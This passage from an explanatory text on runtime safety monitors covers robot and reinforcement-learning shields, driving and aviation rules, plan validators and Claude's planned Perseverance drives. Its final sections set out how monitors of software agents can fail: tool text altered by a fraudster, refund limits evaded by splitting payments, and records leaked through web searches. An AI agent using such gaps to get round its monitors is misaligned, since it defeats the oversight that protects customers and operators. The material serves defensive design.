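| Test | How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the equations used in the proof | 0.05 s | 0.98 m |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | 0.05 s | 3.28 m |
| The same | 0.5 s | 0.81 m |
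| Real robot, circular paths | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| The same | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| The same | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The guarantee held in all 4,000 simulated runs that used the proof's equations. It failed badly on the real robot, because those equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier and restored safety in these tests. But the researchers chose how much further by trial, so the real robot's safety depends on measurements as well as on the proof.

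The tests also showed that combining safe parts can be unsafe. Jäger and colleagues had two versions of the safe controller, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that recovered sooner. With a half-second prediction, either version alone kept the robot within 1 metre in all 86 interventions. When the monitor could switch between the two, the robot went outside that limit three times in 43 interventions. They traced the violations to direct switches to the fast version.

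Finally, they let a network that had learned from recorded human driving steer the robot around an urban test track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Excluding interventions at the start and end of the route, the safe controller intervened about once per run, never for longer than 1.05 seconds, and the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres. The monitor therefore took little control away from the network. None of the three runs had a violation, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with violations in as many as 63% of runs.

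### Shields for learned policies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to networks that learn by trial and error. A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions during and after training, and otherwise leaves the network free to choose. It can give the network a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe action after the network has chosen it. A shield also needs to look ahead. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, so the shield must also keep it out of every state from which it could no longer stop in time.

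*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to find those states with a model of the environment. The algorithm starts by marking every state in which harm has occurred, such as one where a drone has hit a building. It then marks each state where, whatever the drone does, some possible gust of wind would carry it into a marked state. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to mark. From any unmarked state, the drone always has an action that leads to another unmarked state, whatever the wind does. The shield allows only such actions, which gives an absolute guarantee of safety within the model.

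Absolute safety is often unattainable, since another aircraft might behave in a wildly irregular way. A shield can instead block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′),

where p(s′) is the lowest probability of later harm that any policy could achieve from the next state s′. Suppose that driving along an icy pavement gives the delivery robot a 10% chance of sliding to the kerb, and that even the best policy has a 5% chance of ending up in the road from there. If the robot is otherwise safe, the risk is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action, and one with a threshold of 0.001 would block it.

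Pranger and Könighofer tried both thresholds in a small grid world with slippery tiles beside lava. With either shield, the network earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it also learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. Their software has to store every state individually, so it works only for small problems. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but a street full of pedestrians can produce far more.

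Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield for simulated driving that works from a budget. The developers decide how much total risk B is acceptable over T steps. If the car has used up C by step t, the shield allows it at most

(B − C)/(T − t)

at the next step, and less in dense or rapidly changing traffic. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car uses 8 in the first 50 steps, the limit drops to 0.04.

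Over four driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate of the same trained network from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Some collisions remained because the shield limits an estimate of risk based on the distance to other vehicles, and that estimate does not capture every crash. Tomashevskiy also derives a bound on how much reward the shield can cost,

ηΔ/(1 − γ),

where η is the probability of an intervention at any step, Δ is the most reward that one intervention can cost and γ is the discount on future rewards. With η = 5%, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1. In effect, the formula counts only the reward lost at the moment of each intervention, so it may be too optimistic if one unnecessary stop makes a car miss its exit.

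### Rules for roads and aircraft

Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns ideas about careful driving into formulas. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2bᵣ − v_f²/2b_f.

The rear car travels at vᵣ, takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate during that time at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at no less than bᵣ. The front car travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. If both cars are doing 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², bᵣ is 5 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. When the gap is smaller than that, the rear car has to brake.

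The guarantee is conditional. If every road user follows the rules and the assumed values are right, nobody crashes, and a car that follows the rules does not cause a crash, as the rules define cause. But if the front car braked at 12 m/s², the rear car would need a gap of 38 metres, and 29 metres would be too short. A larger assumed b_f would prevent this crash but require longer gaps in all traffic. Such checks suit learned driving planners because they apply to a trajectory, whatever produced it.

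The standards body ASTM International published F3269 for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft systems in 2021. The standard describes a run-time assurance architecture in which a safety monitor watches a complex function and can hand control to a recovery function. For a flying delivery robot, the monitor might enforce a minimum height and a list of forbidden areas, and the recovery function might make the robot climb or land. Developers who follow F3269 still have to show that the recovery function keeps the aircraft safe from every state in which the monitor might trigger it.

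In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, clause 10.2.2 covers ways of detecting when to switch, and clause 10.2.3 covers a supervision function whose constraints keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. The speed limits in the rover's outer zones are an example of supervision, because the network keeps steering while the safe software caps the rover's speed. Any guarantee covers only the constraints that the developers have written and implemented correctly.

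### Checking a symbolic plan

When a plan is a list of named actions, a validator can check the whole list before the first action. It needs the same kind of action model as a classical planner:

```
validate(plan, state, goal):
    for action in plan:
        if the preconditions of action do not hold in state:
            return "invalid"
        state = (state − delete(action)) ∪ add(action)
    return "valid" if goal holds in state, otherwise "invalid"
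```

Suppose a language model proposes that the delivery robot go to the school, load the parcel, go to the door and unload. The validator applies the first action, which puts the robot at the school. The next action requires the robot and the parcel to be in the same place, but the parcel is still at the depot, so the validator rejects the plan. VAL, a program long used in planning competitions, checks plans this way and can also handle actions that take time.

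Any planner becomes sound if a validator discards its invalid plans, because every remaining plan solves the problem as modeled. The combination may not be complete, though, since a learned planner might never propose a valid plan even when one exists.

The refund desk could run a validator on each plan its model writes before calling any tools. If `issue_refund` has the precondition "order not yet refunded" and the effect "order refunded", the validator will reject every plan that refunds an order twice. It cannot catch problems that the action model omits, such as a closed account, so Foster's action–model boundary limits validators too.

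### Perseverance's drives in December 2025

Signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer a Mars rover in real time, so for 28 years people have planned the rovers' routes. They study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude analysed images from orbit and data on slopes, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

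Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own drafts, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

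People shaped the drives, although NASA JPL writes that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. The caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* explains that rover drivers set the first short stretch on 10 December, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes to Claude's plans. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

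Claude had not seen those pictures. A checker with only the orbital images might also have missed the problem, so the independent information probably mattered as much as the second check.

The rover's own software also planned during the drive. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows it comparing possible paths to a waypoint from moment to moment. NASA allowed this software to choose routes only inside marked "keep-in zones". Claude's plan was complete before the engineers sent it, so they had far more time to check it than the 50 milliseconds available to the delivery robot's monitor.

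The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce usable routes within this process. They are weak evidence of how often its routes would fail without review, because there were only two and people had corrected the plans first. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes.

### What a monitor depends on

A monitor prevents only the harms its designers have described. Jäger and colleagues' monitor measures the robot's distance from its path, so it would not intervene if the robot drove at a pedestrian standing on that path. The city's half-metre rule would protect that pedestrian, but not someone who steps into the road to avoid the robot.

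The machine also needs a safe fallback. Könighofer and colleagues point out that nobody can compute a shield if no safe action exists, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement where possible. In that case, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least risky action available. Tomashevskiy's proof assumes that an acceptable fallback always exists. A robot on a pavement can usually stop, but stopping on a level crossing may be the worst thing it could do. An aircraft has to reach a runway, and the set of states from which it can do so shrinks as it burns fuel.

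Even a correct rule fails if the monitor cannot detect the obstacle. Nesti and colleagues' monitor uses only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, because it is more accurate than estimating distance from camera images and its data can be interpreted without a trained network. If the monitor had taken its list of obstacles from the planner's own perception network, both could have failed when that network missed a child. Separate sensors reduce that risk but can still miss obstacles, as lidar can with a glass door.

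A series of individually acceptable steps can also end badly. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a rule that the total probability of harm must not exceed 10%. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of causing harm. A shield that looks only forward might allow B every time, since choosing A from then on would keep the remaining risk at 10%. If the network chooses B at all four steps, the probability of harm is

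1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

The shield can prevent this by recording whether the network has already chosen B, or by keeping a budget, as Tomashevskiy's shield does. Designers have to know in advance which quantity will accumulate.

### Software agents with open-ended tools

All these conditions are harder to meet for a software agent than for a vehicle. In the braking example, three numbers are enough to predict whether the vehicle can stop. But if the refund agent has a tool that runs any code the model writes, the monitor has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any procedure that answers such questions correctly for every program. A monitor could reject every program it cannot prove harmless, but it would also reject many useful ones.

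A software agent also lacks a reliable equivalent of the brakes. Stopping it does not recall an email it has sent, and stopping it halfway through reorganising a database may leave the records worse than before. Developers can sometimes create a recoverable state by adding a delay. If a reviewer needs up to 20 minutes to spot a bad refund and 5 minutes to cancel it, the shop can hold every refund for at least 25 minutes, which serves the same purpose as the vehicle's 50 metres. Holding refunds does not protect a customer's address that the agent includes in a web search, because sending the search discloses the address immediately.

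The monitor's information may also be unreliable. It receives the agent's requests and the text that tools return, and other people may have written that text. If a fraudster alters a tracking page to list a delivered parcel as lost, a refund for that parcel could satisfy every rule.

Harmful sequences of individually permitted steps are easy to construct. A limit of £50 per refund does not stop an agent from paying ten refunds of £45, though a daily budget would. An agent can also leak a record in two ordinary steps, by reading it and then putting its contents into a web search. To catch this, the monitor would have to track what the agent has read and recognise it in later requests, even if reworded. Blocking all web searches after the agent has opened a record would be simpler and safer, but the agent could then not check whether a strike had delayed the parcel.

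Developers can make the monitor's job easier by giving the agent only a few narrow tools whose effects they understand. The original refund agent's five tools nearly fit this description. An agent limited to such tools can't write the kind of program that the upgraded model wrote in the investigation step to compare delivery times across a region.
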